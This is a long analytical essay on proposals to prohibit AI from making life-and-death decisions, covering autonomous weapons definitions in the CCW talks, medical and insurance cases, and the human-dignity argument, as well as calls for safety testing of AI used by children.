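# Prohibiting AI in life-and-death decisions and children's exposure to unregulated AI: the arguments and the existing rules

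## The two demands and where they come from

Armies use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, insurers use it to judge claims for treatment, and children use it for homework and companionship. These uses have prompted two demands, that no machine should decide whether a person lives or dies and that companies should not try out untested AI on children. The demands have different histories and critics, but campaigners and diplomats now often make them together.

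Both demands appear in *Governing AI for Humanity*, a September 2024 report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set up the body a year earlier to recommend ways of governing AI internationally. In Box 3, on security, its members cited legal and moral grounds for their view that "kill decisions should not be automated through AI". They wanted clear red lines against relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously. They also backed the call for states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026 on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. By the body's count, 120 states supported such a treaty. Box 5, on children, contains the other demand: "Children should not be used as subjects for AI experimentation."

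Neither demand is binding. The members sat in a personal capacity and described the text as a "majority consensus" that no member had to endorse in full. Neither demand is among their seven numbered recommendations, which concern institutions such as a scientific panel and a global fund. Box 3 gives the members' own view of what states should do, while Box 5 only summarises measures that came up in the body's consultations. The sentence on experimentation in Box 5 appears beside advice on privacy and data protection and does not define an experiment. Readers could take it as a rule about research on children or, more broadly, as a rule about every chatbot that reaches a child untested.

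### How the demands spread

Guterres interprets both demands broadly. He took the red line on autonomous targeting to the Security Council in December 2024 (UN Geneva, 2024). On 6 July 2026, he opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva with a speech (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He called killer robots "morally repugnant" and said that international law must ban them. He also said that in justice, healthcare and policing, "machines can inform, but humans must decide". On children he said, "No child should be a guinea pig for unregulated AI", and he proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge. Companies that took the pledge would run child-specific safety tests, under independent oversight, on any system a child can access, keep their AI from generating sexual images of children, and connect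 children in distress to human help. In Shanghai later that month he made both demands together (UN News, *Guterres*, 2026), and he had by then broadened the "kill decisions" of 2024 to "every life-and-death decision", which covers hospitals and insurers as well as armies.

The best-known text in the United States is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed it, including Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. In the original PDF, however, the signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles.

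The organisers invited nobody from the AI industry to the New Orleans meeting that approved the text. Emilia Javorsky of the institute told Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, that this was "a very deliberate design choice" because corporate interests tend to take over any room they are in. That is a fair reason. Every principle won the support of at least 94% of those attending, but this agreement is weaker evidence because the organisers chose who attended. One prominent industry figure, Microsoft AI chief executive Mustafa Suleyman, has since signed.

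The declaration also only partly matches the two demands. Joe Allen, who was in New Orleans, told Nguyen that participants quickly agreed that lethal autonomous weapons should not be solely AI-powered. But the only weapons the published principles mention are weapons of mass destruction, which AI systems must not be able to control. The opening principle is that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions", and a general who chose to delegate targeting could claim to be following it. The text is firmer on children. It would bar companies from exploiting children through emotional attachment and require tests of chatbots before release, "like drugs", for effects such as increased suicidal thinking. The testing rule covers users of every age.

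The institute also commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely US voters in February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports that 80% preferred a statement in which humans stay in charge of AI, while 10% preferred one in which AI moves fast under light rules. On a second pair of statements, about relationships and children, the split was 73% to 15%. Majorities of that size, among both Trump and Harris voters, are unlikely to be due to wording alone, but the wording did help. The winning statement in the first pair combined human control with privacy, protection for children and corporate accountability. In the second pair, a single statement covered both AI tutors and AI companions, so respondents who liked the tutors but not the companions had no option that matched their view. The closest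 the poll came to testing the children's demand on its own was a separate item, in which 74% agreed that chatbots should undergo safety testing before release. The published results include no question about autonomous weapons or medical decisions.

In July 2026, on the eve of the Geneva meeting, a coalition under the British-based children's rights group 5Rights made the most specific version of the children's demand in 5Rights Foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children*. (Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments to make AI safe for children* (2026), a nearly identical release, gives the number as "more than 50" organisations and experts.) The coalition asked governments for ten measures. The central one is precertification, which would require a company to show that a system affecting children is safe before selling it. Others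 would penalise companies that contribute to violations of children's rights and prohibit designs that manipulate children or foster dependency. UN agencies had already urged governments to act in ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), and Pope Leo XIV had warned of AI's dangers to humanity in his first encyclical. The coalition also cited a consultation of more than 1,100 children in 49 countries. Their biggest worry, at 68%, was algorithms amplifying fake information, which is not the harm precertification most obviously addresses.

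That same week in Geneva, France, Spain and Kenya launched a separate intergovernmental group with a confusingly similar purpose, the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence. It had 18 member states, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026). The United States and China, home to many of the largest AI companies, were not among them, as Mediafax's *ONU, UNICEF și peste 20 de state, coaliție pentru protectia copiilor* noted.

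The main resistance to a weapons ban comes from military powers. The United States, Russia and Israel have opposed negotiating a binding one, according to Common Dreams' *AI 'Must Be Governed,' Says UN Chief, Sounding Alarm Over Killer Robots*, and defenders of the weapons argue that they are inevitable and could spare civilians. Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the arms company Anduril, says the choice is between smart weapons and dumb ones. Some scholars also reject the moral case for a ban. Semafor's *UN Secretary-General seeks ban on AI weapons* mentions a roboticist who thinks machines distinguish combatants from civilians better than scared soldiers do, and a philosopher who would be glad to spare young people the moral burden of fighting. On the civilian side, opponents object more to AI rules in general than to protecting children. President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" in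 September 2026 and argued that fear of the technology could make the US lose its contest with China, according to The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026). Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, suspects regulatory capture, in which big companies ask for rules that will keep out their rivals. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University thinks "blanket mandates" to slow AI development might do more harm than good, though he supports compulsory testing and liability for harm.

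### What a prohibition could mean

Guterres's formula, that machines inform and humans decide, depends on distinguishing decision-support systems, which recommend, score or rank while a person formally decides, from autonomous systems, which act on their own output. That distinction is harder to apply in practice. The Israeli army has used software called Habsora to pick targets for air strikes, with officers ordering the attacks. An Israeli intelligence source quoted by Common Dreams said such systems had turned the army into a "mass assassination factory". If an officer's order counts as the decision, a rule against machines that decide would not cover Habsora.

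"Prohibit" is just as ambiguous. It can refer to at least four kinds of rule, which differ mainly in who has to prove what.

- A ban forbids a use outright, and no evidence of good performance lifts it. Guterres wants one for killer robots.
- A moratorium forbids a use until a date or a condition arrives. The Pro-Human signatories want one on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and strong public support.
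- A licence lets a product onto the market once its maker has shown that it is safe, as with new medicines. Precertification is a licence.
- A duty of care requires no permission. The company sells the product, must take reasonable care, and pays if it did not. Usually the injured person has to prove the failure, after the harm.

A company can satisfy the most common form of the demand about children by testing its product, so the demand is not a full prohibition. Its strictness depends on the test. A licence that required proof that a chatbot is harmless over a whole childhood would amount to a ban, because nobody can show this before any child has grown up with the chatbot.

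A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and a statute binds the people and companies it covers. A declaration or a pledge has no legal force of its own, although it can shape later law. The coalition is only partly right that its measures are not new obligations because governments already accepted them under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The Convention binds every UN member except the United States, which never ratified it. But its duties are general and fall on states, and for most AI companies a requirement to prove safety before sale would be new.

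"Unregulated" also needs care, because people use it in three senses. It can mean that no rule applies, which is rarely true: a chatbot is still subject to ordinary consumer law in most rich countries. It can mean that nobody has to test the product before release, which is Guterres's complaint when he contrasts AI with toys and medicines. Or it can mean that rules exist but nobody enforces them. The joint statement, 5Rights Foundation's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* (2026), comes close to this last sense: "The challenge is no longer knowing what to do. It is doing it." Each sense calls for a different remedy, and a new statute does little about a lack of enforcement.

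The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the broadest binding law on the subject, bans a short list of uses, including exploiting a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It permits a longer list of "high-risk" uses, such as marking exams, triaging emergency patients and pricing health insurance, on conditions that include risk management and human oversight. It exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not regulate autonomous weapons.

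### Objections that survive a perfect machine

People who support the same rule may have different reasons for it, and the difference matters when the technology improves. An intrinsic objection to a use of AI holds even if the machine performs perfectly. Suppose someone thinks it wrong for a machine to kill a person because no human being has weighed that person's life. Data showing that the weapon never hits a civilian will not change their mind, and should not, because their objection is not about accuracy. A contingent objection depends on facts that could change. If someone objects to a chatbot because it misses signs that a child is suicidal, a version that reliably catches those signs and brings in help removes the objection.

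Guterres's phrases fall on either side of this line. "Some decisions must remain forever human" is an intrinsic objection, while the rule that children should not have a system before anyone has proven it safe is contingent, because it would no longer apply once someone had. Each demand, however, has both intrinsic and contingent grounds. The Advisory Body gave legal as well as moral grounds for its position on weapons, and some of the legal ones, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, are standards that a good enough machine might meet. The children's demand also has an intrinsic basis. Guterres said in Geneva that someone is running an experiment on whole societies "without consent", and experimenting on people without their consent wrongs them even if it turns out well.

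The distinction matters for the choice of rule. Contingent objections lead naturally to a licence or a moratorium, so arguing from today's error rates to a permanent ban requires a further argument. Enforcement problems sometimes provide one. If inspectors cannot check how well a weapon performs in battle, or if every exception will invite another, a flat ban may be the better rule even though the objection behind it is contingent. Those claims about enforcement need their own evidence.

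The two demands have two things in common beyond the speeches. First, the people affected usually cannot refuse. Nobody asks the person a drone is targeting for consent, patients seldom have a say in what software their insurer uses, and a child may have to use whatever the school has bought. Second, the harm may be irreversible. Death is, and the Pro-Human signatories worry about "critical periods" in childhood, when a child who misses certain experiences may not get them back. Society can let people try most new products and fix the problems later, because unhappy users can leave and companies can repair most of the damage. The case for checking first is much stronger when people can't leave and the damage can't be repaired.

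The parallel is imperfect. Many children seek out chatbots, parents can sometimes refuse on their behalf, and it takes evidence to establish whether the harm lasts, whereas death is permanent. Irreversibility is also an argument against prohibition in some cases. In the same Geneva speech, Guterres praised AI that reads a woman's scan in a rural clinic within minutes and catches her cancer in time. If that clinic has no radiologist, prohibiting the AI could cause irreversible harm.

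## What counts as leaving a life-and-death decision to a machine

A rule against leaving life-and-death decisions to machines needs a definition that covers the cases people object to and excludes the rest. Diplomats have spent more than a decade looking for such a definition for weapons. Hospitals, cars and insurance companies raise cases the diplomats never had to consider, and some are harder than the weapons cases.

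### The diplomats' definition

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 its group of government experts adopted a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system in paragraph 25 of its final report. The chair had stopped the clock, and the talks actually ended early on 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The text describes the weapons that future rules might cover but does not ban them, and it is non-binding, as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported.

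GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December working draft, covered a combination of weapons and technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. For example, an operator might send a drone over a valley to destroy tanks. The drone finds something tank-shaped, compares it with a stored profile and attacks. The operator chose tanks in general but not that tank, and may not know when or where the drone will strike. The draft covered a weapon even if a person had set the parameters of its targets. Without that rule the definition would cover almost nothing, because people always set some parameters.

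The September text keeps the rule but changes the wording around it. In the Greek version given by InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), the main sentence now mentions striking the target by force. "Can" has become "is capable of". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said for the record that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Under this test, a maker could not avoid the rule by calling an armed drone a surveillance aircraft.

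The biggest change is that a weapon now falls outside the description when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. The December draft had no such exclusion. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at Exeter, traces the sentence to 5 March 2026 in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) and thinks it draws the line in the right place. Sari reasons that if a person has already chosen the one radar station a missile is to hit, the missile is only carrying out the strike, even if it uses sensors to hit more accurately.

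The word "group" is a problem because, if it covers "the enemy tanks in this valley", the exclusion leaves the definition with almost nothing to cover. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the final week's debate, records Bangladesh asking for "a group of specific targets" instead, so that a person would have to determine each target in the group. The word order did not change, but the chair recorded an understanding that the attackers must have determined the group themselves, which gives Bangladesh most of what it wanted. His example was a particular formation they had identified. A weapon that looks for its own targets within a category still falls under the definition. That depends on the chair's explanation, though, and a government that dislikes it can point out that the text is looser.

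Ireland had a different worry, which the explanation does not address. The longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels, the less reliable the operator's original assessment becomes. An officer may correctly identify a formation at dawn, but some of its soldiers may have surrendered by noon. For this reason, Brazil wanted to tie the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack.

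Delegates also argued about whether "identify" belongs beside "select" and "engage". The chair dropped the word in May 2025 and restored it that December. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports fears that adding it would narrow the definition. If a weapon must perform all three tasks alone, a token human contribution to one of them could take it out of scope. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari argues that counting verbs is the wrong approach. Even with a very autonomous weapon, he says, people choose the category of target, build the profile and set how close a match must be. The machine then gathers the data and determines whether a particular object matches. He prefers to ask which of these tasks people do before launch and which they leave to the machine. That question also applies outside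 war, where the word "engage" doesn't fit.

### In, on and out of the loop

A more familiar scheme classifies weapons by the human's role. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, sets it out, and *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reproduces it. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person interrupts it. With a human out of the loop, a person neither approves nor interrupts the machine's actions. The CCW description depends on what a weapon can do, so it can cover a weapon that someone is supervising.

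These labels are useful, but they do not match what people object to. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, protects ships by searching for incoming missiles, assessing the threat and firing without operator input. The crew may be watching but has only seconds to react, yet few people want to ban it. A commander who has an hour to study each proposed air strike is in the loop, yet many people object to what the commander's software does. The human's position matters only in combination with the time available and what is at stake.

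### Weapons on both sides of the line

Britain argued in 2018 that the Phalanx gun only detects targets that fit parameters set by its controller, and does not select them by its own reasoning. That argument fails on the chair's reading of the September text, because the gun finds its own targets within a category. The text's description therefore covers a weapon usually used against missiles with nobody aboard, in places with few civilians. This would be a serious fault in a ban, but it is a smaller one in a description of what to regulate. According to Sari's essay, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would prohibit only unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and would restrict the rest.

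Landmines pose the opposite problem. A mine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps decades after the person who laid it has died. If the objection to autonomous weapons is that nobody considered the victim, it applies to mines more clearly than to any drone. Yet governments in the CCW generally don't count mines as autonomous weapons, since a separate protocol regulates them. Sari adds that a mine does not select targets, because it only reacts to pressure or proximity and does not compare candidates. He is right about the word "select", but a weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a child is no better morally for being simple. Most countries have joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, so the gap is more in the definition of autonomous weapons than in the law.

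Most campaigners are thinking of loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. Israel's Harpy listens for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile air defences and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar falls silent. Nobody needs to know beforehand where the radar is. An ordinary anti-radar missile homes in on the same kind of signal, but a person has already chosen the radar. The two weapons could destroy the same radar and kill the same crew, yet only the Harpy would be in scope. Sari notes that if the attackers widen the missile's search area enough, it will find its own target much as the Harpy does. The same missile can therefore be in or out of scope depending on its orders, which is hard to reconcile with a main sentence based on what a weapon can do.

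Sari argues that it matters whether a person chose the particular radar, because knowing that a category of object is a lawful target doesn't show that the object in front of the sensor belongs to it. Mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, for example, but someone or something still has to establish that a given vehicle is a launcher and not a civilian van. People can do this before they attack if they pick the target themselves, but if the weapon picks it, only the weapon can.

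### Machines that rescue

Taken literally, a rule that "no machine may decide who lives" would ban defibrillators. The public kind, found in railway stations, reads the heart's rhythm through two pads and determines whether an electric shock could restore a normal one. If so, most models prompt the bystander to press a button, and fully automatic ones deliver the shock themselves. If not, the device withholds the shock, and the bystander cannot overrule it. Implanted defibrillators involve even less human control. A doctor programs the heart rates at which the device will act, and months later it may deliver a shock within seconds while the patient is asleep. No one approves that shock, and most patients would not want to wait for someone to do so.

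People accept defibrillators mostly because they save lives, even though they sometimes shock a heart that doesn't need it and public ones can wrongly withhold a shock. A deeper difference from the uses people object to is that a defibrillator serves one person's interests. People choose whom it treats, and nothing in its program trades that patient's life for someone else's benefit. A cardiac arrest also leaves little time, and there is seldom a cardiologist nearby, so prohibiting the machine from deciding whether to shock would usually leave no one to decide, and the patient would die.

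Automatic emergency braking is similar. When a car's sensors detect an imminent crash and the driver has not reacted, the car brakes. The EU has required the feature in all new cars since July 2024. A driver can usually override it by steering or accelerating. A false alarm can cause a crash with the car behind, so the system can hurt a stranger who never agreed to it. But it brakes for whatever is in the way without choosing whom to harm, which makes it different from a car that chose which of two pedestrians to hit.

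### Recommendations, formulas and refusals

A rule that no machine may fire is too narrow because it doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. Habsora, the Israeli army's targeting software, reportedly checks that a flagged telephone number is at a given address before it suggests a target to an officer. Such software falls outside the CCW description because a human always makes a decision between its output and the use of force. Sari concedes that some of these systems leave the operator with little to do except confirm. If the officer approves every suggestion as a formality, the software has decided who dies.

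An older case shows how this can happen even when a person does the firing. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the soldiers, who had about a minute to act, launched. A rule requiring a human to fire would not have prevented the deaths.

Organ allocation is harder, because putting one patient first means passing over another. Since 2002 the US transplant system has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by MELD, a score that uses blood tests to estimate the risk of dying within three months. The sickest compatible patients generally come first. A surgeon may turn down an organ on a patient's behalf, but nobody weighs the person at the top of the list against the person who is tenth. A ban on letting formulas decide who lives would probably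 cover this use of MELD.

Most people accept the formula for allocating donor livers, and for good reasons. There are too few livers, so any method will leave somebody out. The formula replaced a system that relied more on waiting time and doctors' subjective impressions. It is public, and the transplant system changed it in 2023 after evidence that it had understated how ill women were. Someone could also work it out with a pocket calculator, which suggests that the machine is not really the issue. People made the decision when they wrote the rule that the computer applies.

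By that reasoning, though, people also made the decision when they laid the mine. Both rules are old by the time they affect anybody, but the transplant system applies its rule to recent blood tests and can change that rule, whereas the mine responds only to a footstep and nobody revisits the decision to lay it. So how far ahead people set a rule matters less than whether anyone or anything checks the relevant facts again before it takes effect. Ireland made this point about weapons that roam for a long time.

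Hospital triage scores resemble the liver formula when beds or equipment run short. New York's 2015 guidelines for rationing ventilators in a pandemic rank patients by a score of how badly their organs are failing, but give the decision to a triage officer or committee. When an insurer refuses to pay for treatment, a patient can appeal or try to find the money elsewhere, but the refusal may be as final as any ranking if the patient can do neither before the disease advances.

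### A test and its limits

These cases suggest that people have left a life-and-death decision to a machine when its output in practice settles whether a particular person lives, the result goes against that person, and nobody has judged the case or could change the result in time. This test excludes the defibrillator, whose output doesn't go against the patient, and emergency braking and guns that shoot at missiles, which aren't directed at a particular person. It includes target software whose operators approve everything, because the software in practice settles the result, and an insurer whose appeals take longer than the patient has, because nobody can change the result in time.

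The test still covers the liver formula, so a ban based on it would need an exception for rationing by a public rule. Anyone who writes that exception has to explain why an insurer's formula should not qualify. Livers are scarce whoever decides, while an insurer that refuses treatment keeps the money. This difference only partly justifies excluding insurers, because premiums are limited too and public health systems also refuse treatments over cost.

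It also depends on facts that are hard to inspect, such as whether an officer really considered a strike. A weapon's capability is easier to check, at least when inspectors have access to it. That is a good argument for the CCW's approach, even though the approach covers the Phalanx and leaves out Habsora. Here is how the nine cases compare.

| Case | Harms or rescues | Picks out an individual | Can a person intervene in time? | Can people undo a mistake? | When people fixed the rule | Left to the machine? |
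|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator, public or implanted | Rescues | No, people attach or implant it | Public: can withhold a shock on push-button models. Implanted: rarely | Sometimes, as it checks the rhythm again | Months or years before | No |
| Automatic emergency braking | Rescues, with some risk to others | No | Sometimes, by steering or accelerating | Not after a crash | Years before | No |
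| Landmine | Harms | Yes, whoever sets it off | No | No | On laying it, perhaps decades before | Yes |
| Ship's missile defence | Destroys missiles; can kill aircrew | Usually a missile | Barely, within seconds | No | Before switching it to automatic | Only against crewed targets |
| Loitering munition | Harms | Yes, a particular object and the people there | Depends on the model | No | Before launch | Yes, if it finds its own target |
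| Target-recommendation software | Harms, through a human order | Yes | Yes, if given time and information | Only before the strike | When setting up the software | If approval is a formality |
| Organ allocation formula | Rescues one, passes over another | Yes | Surgeon can decline an offer | Only if another organ arrives in time | Years before, with revisions | Yes, by a public rule |
| Hospital triage score | Either, when supplies run short | Yes | Yes, if staff can depart from it | Often, by reassessing the patient | Years before | If staff follow it automatically |
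| Insurer's refusal to pay | Harms by withholding | Yes | Yes, if a reviewer reads the file | Often, if the appeal is quick | When writing the criteria | If nobody judges the case in time |

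## The argument from human dignity

A definition can establish that people have left a killing to a machine, but not that this was wrong. The argument from human dignity holds that it is wrong in itself. According to its supporters, a person who dies because a machine selected them suffers a wrong in addition to death, whether they are an enemy soldier or a civilian.

Christof Heyns brought the argument to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 as special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an independent expert on unlawful killing. He asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let "lethal autonomous robots" determine whom to kill, even if they could obey the law of armed conflict and would save lives overall. If so, he wrote, "no other consideration can justify" deploying them, however competent they are. He leaned towards thinking it was wrong, because a human being ought to make the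 decision and take responsibility for each life lost, and machines "lack morality and mortality". His recommendations were milder. He asked the Council to call for national moratoria until states agreed on a framework, and said anyone who wanted to use the weapons should have to show that a specific use was acceptable. That requirement implies that evidence could justify some uses, which it could not do if letting machines determine whom to kill is inherently wrong.

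Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, had already drawn a firmer conclusion from the law. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, starts from the rule that civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in fighting. Under Red Cross guidelines, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to do enough harm, does that harm directly, and is designed to help one side against the other. A man who shoots at soldiers to stop them unlawfully killing his family does not meet the last condition, so somebody has to interpret what he is doing and why. Asaro compares this to a trial, where due process means being able to question a rule, and its use in one's own case, before people who can understand the answer. He would not accept a machine in that role, however well it performed. He also expects the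 human to have enough time and information to judge, since someone who has to confirm a stream of targets without them "may be no better than an automaton".

Pope Leo XIV put forward the widest version in May 2026. In paragraphs 198 to 200 of his encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) *Magnifica Humanitas*, he forbids entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. This covers more than war, but war is one of his concerns. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) includes his warning that AI can make war easier by speeding up lethal decisions.

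The common core of these texts looks like this:

1. Killing a person is permissible only if someone recognises that person's worth and judges that there is sufficient reason for the death.
2. A machine can neither recognise a person's worth nor make that judgement.
3. When people leave the decision to a machine, nobody else does the recognising and judging.
4. So people may not leave the decision to a machine.

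Writers seldom state the third line, but the argument fails without it, because a person elsewhere in the process might supply what the machine lacks. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reports a distinction between the killer's duty to act on a considered judgement and the victim's right to some chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. The distinction matters because people can sometimes waive their own rights, but the killer's duty might hold whatever the victim wants.

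### Shells, mines and hatred

Artillery crews rarely see the people they kill, and landmines kill without an operator. If dignity requires that someone recognise each victim as an individual, most modern warfare violates dignity, and the argument becomes a case for pacifism.

Defenders answer that recognising people does not require knowing who they are. *Robots and Respect* (Sparrow, 2016) takes the idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we must treat an enemy as a subject, someone to whom we are doing something, and not merely as part of a situation. An artillery officer can do that for strangers beyond the horizon by asking whether they are soldiers and whether civilians live nearby. Mines are a harder case, though Heyns thought the lack of human deliberation was one reason for the treaty against them. The history gives him only limited support. *Prohibiting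 Autonomous Weapons* (Rosert and Sauer, 2019) argues that the campaign succeeded by presenting mines as weapons that cannot tell a soldier from an innocent civilian, an objection that a smarter mine might meet.

Hatred is a bigger problem for the argument, because soldiers sometimes kill people whose worth they deny, and the killing can still be lawful. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that something is wrong with sending a soldier to war if he kills out of racism, or if he is a sociopath who feels no moral reasons, even if he follows every rule. Armies can't screen out every sociopath, but they think a state that chose to send large numbers of them would be doing something worse, and that a state that sends autonomous weapons makes a similar choice, because such weapons might make all the right decisions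 but would not make them for the right reasons.

Two of the three, Purves and Jenkins, later conceded in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, written with Skerker, that this objection "cuts both ways". A machine that cannot act for good reasons cannot act for bad ones either, so if most soldiers killed from evil motives, concern about motives would favour the machines. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) goes further and argues that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reason is preferable to ordinary troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Simpson's *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024) rejects the 2015 argument as unsound. The comparison with the sociopath seems to show that a decent soldier is better than a machine with the same aim. Whether a real army is better depends on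 why its soldiers actually kill, which could differ between armies.

Heyns wrote that human soldiers are capable of depravity, but that some show grace and compassion, and a robot built to meet the minimum standard cannot rise above it. This is only partly right. He also noted in the same report that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it could approach a suspicious stranger and hold its fire until the stranger shot first. The law does not demand that much restraint from a frightened young soldier. But engineers can't program a robot to show mercy for a reason that nobody thought of beforehand.

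People may also prefer facing autonomous weapons to facing human soldiers. Sparrow discusses a claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes on militants to operations by the Pakistani army, which did far more damage. Those drones had human pilots, but the same reasoning applies to autonomous weapons. Sparrow calls such consent coerced, because the choice amounts to "accept this risk or we will send something worse". He is right that the preference does not authorise a strike, but it suggests that people in danger care less about how the attacker decides than about their chance of surviving.

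The civilians' preference does not represent the view of the man the drone is targeting. To explain how he might be wronged, Skerker and colleagues propose an implicit contract between combatants, in which soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can understand the value of a life. Under this contract, soldiers have not given an army permission to attack them with a machine. The contract explains why a soldier might have a complaint, but real soldiers never negotiated its terms, and conscripts never agreed to any. A soldier might want different terms if he expected a machine to notice his raised hands more reliably than a nervous gunner would. Skerker and colleagues present the contract mainly as an explanation of why people find these weapons grotesque, and they leave open whether this objection outweighs the lives the weapons might save.

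### Could a machine recognise anyone?

In 2015 it was easier to assume that machines cannot recognise a person's worth. Purves and colleagues had in mind weapons with narrow abilities, which could not play chess, diagnose an illness or hold a conversation. Today's general-purpose AI models can do all three and write a thoughtful page on whether to spare a retreating convoy.

Whether that counts as recognition depends on what recognition requires. If it requires only noticing the relevant facts and responding to them appropriately, a good enough machine could do it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* leans toward this view, arguing that a useful military robot would have to draw the distinctions soldiers draw and that engineers should also want it to respond properly to blame. If recognition requires caring about the person, or having conscious beliefs and desires, fluent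 writing doesn't show that a machine is capable of it. Skerker and colleagues think a machine cannot understand the value of a life because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die. That condition is plausible, but there is no agreed way to check whether a machine meets it. Either way, this part of the argument depends on facts about machines, so the objection that a machine cannot recognise its victims would not apply to one that became a full moral agent.

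Asaro avoids much of this difficulty because he argues that the law requires a human in the role, no matter what machines can do. An officer may delegate authority to a subordinate who can be held responsible for how he uses it, but a machine cannot be held responsible for anything. This reasoning relies more on responsibility than on dignity, however, and responsibility is a separate argument with its own problems.

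### The commander's judgement

The most serious objection is that the officer who launches the weapon does recognise the victims. On this view an autonomous weapon is a tool, like a cruise missile. Sparrow accepts that this objection is strong and doesn't claim to defeat it. He points out that promoters of these weapons praise their ability to make complex decisions alone, and the more the weapons can do this, the harder it is to say that the officer's intention extends to the victim. But he accepts that at least some of the weapons then in development probably had no agency and only carried out the intentions of whoever launched them.

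So Sparrow falls back on what the use of such a weapon expresses. Mutilating a dead enemy causes no pain, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt, and what counts as contempt depends partly on shared conventions. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that are allowed to kill, and infers that using one is disrespectful by current conventions. This inference is weak, because people may dislike the weapons for fear that they will malfunction, and conventions can change once a weapon becomes familiar. Skerker and colleagues add that poison gas and napalm, which people condemn as evil in themselves, are cruel to their victims in a way that an accurate robot need not be.

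A better answer to the officer's claim is to ask how much she knew. Asaro wants an informed and considered human decision "in each and every use of force". If she picked out the particular soldiers, she has made a judgement about them even if the missile steers itself, but if she sent the weapon to look for a category of target, she has judged only the category. Distance alone does not prevent judgement. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that soldiers' virtues still matter in remote warfare, and cite the moral conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine. On this reading, the dignity argument is strong against weapons that search widely for a long time, and weak against a weapon that homes in on a target a person has just examined. The September 2026 text in Geneva draws a line close to this one, for different reasons.

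### Two strikes

Suppose an army truck carrying four soldiers is driving along an empty road at night. In one version, an officer watches it through a drone's camera for ten minutes. She checks that nobody is surrendering or wounded, considers letting the truck go because the front has moved, and orders the strike. In the other version, she switched on an armed drone the previous evening and set it to patrol the district for army trucks. Its software finds the truck, runs the same checks and fires while she is asleep. In both versions, the same missile kills the four soldiers and nobody else is hurt.

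Rosert and Sauer consider the objection that when you are dead, you are dead. They reply that software reduces its victims to data points and strips them of the right to be recognised as human in death. The four soldiers would not have noticed, but people can be wronged without noticing. Similarly, a court wrongs a guilty man if it convicts him without a trial. The analogy is imperfect because the officer's ten minutes are not a trial either, and the soldiers never get to speak to her. But she might let them go for a reason that is on nobody's checklist, a chance they do not have with the software.

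A human operator may consider the passengers of a truck before ordering a strike on it, but they can easily lose that chance. If she glances at the screen for five seconds and presses the button, they have lost it even though a person ordered the strike. If she hates them, they never had it. The wrong therefore comes from the lack of consideration, and having a human operator does not guarantee that the passengers will be considered.

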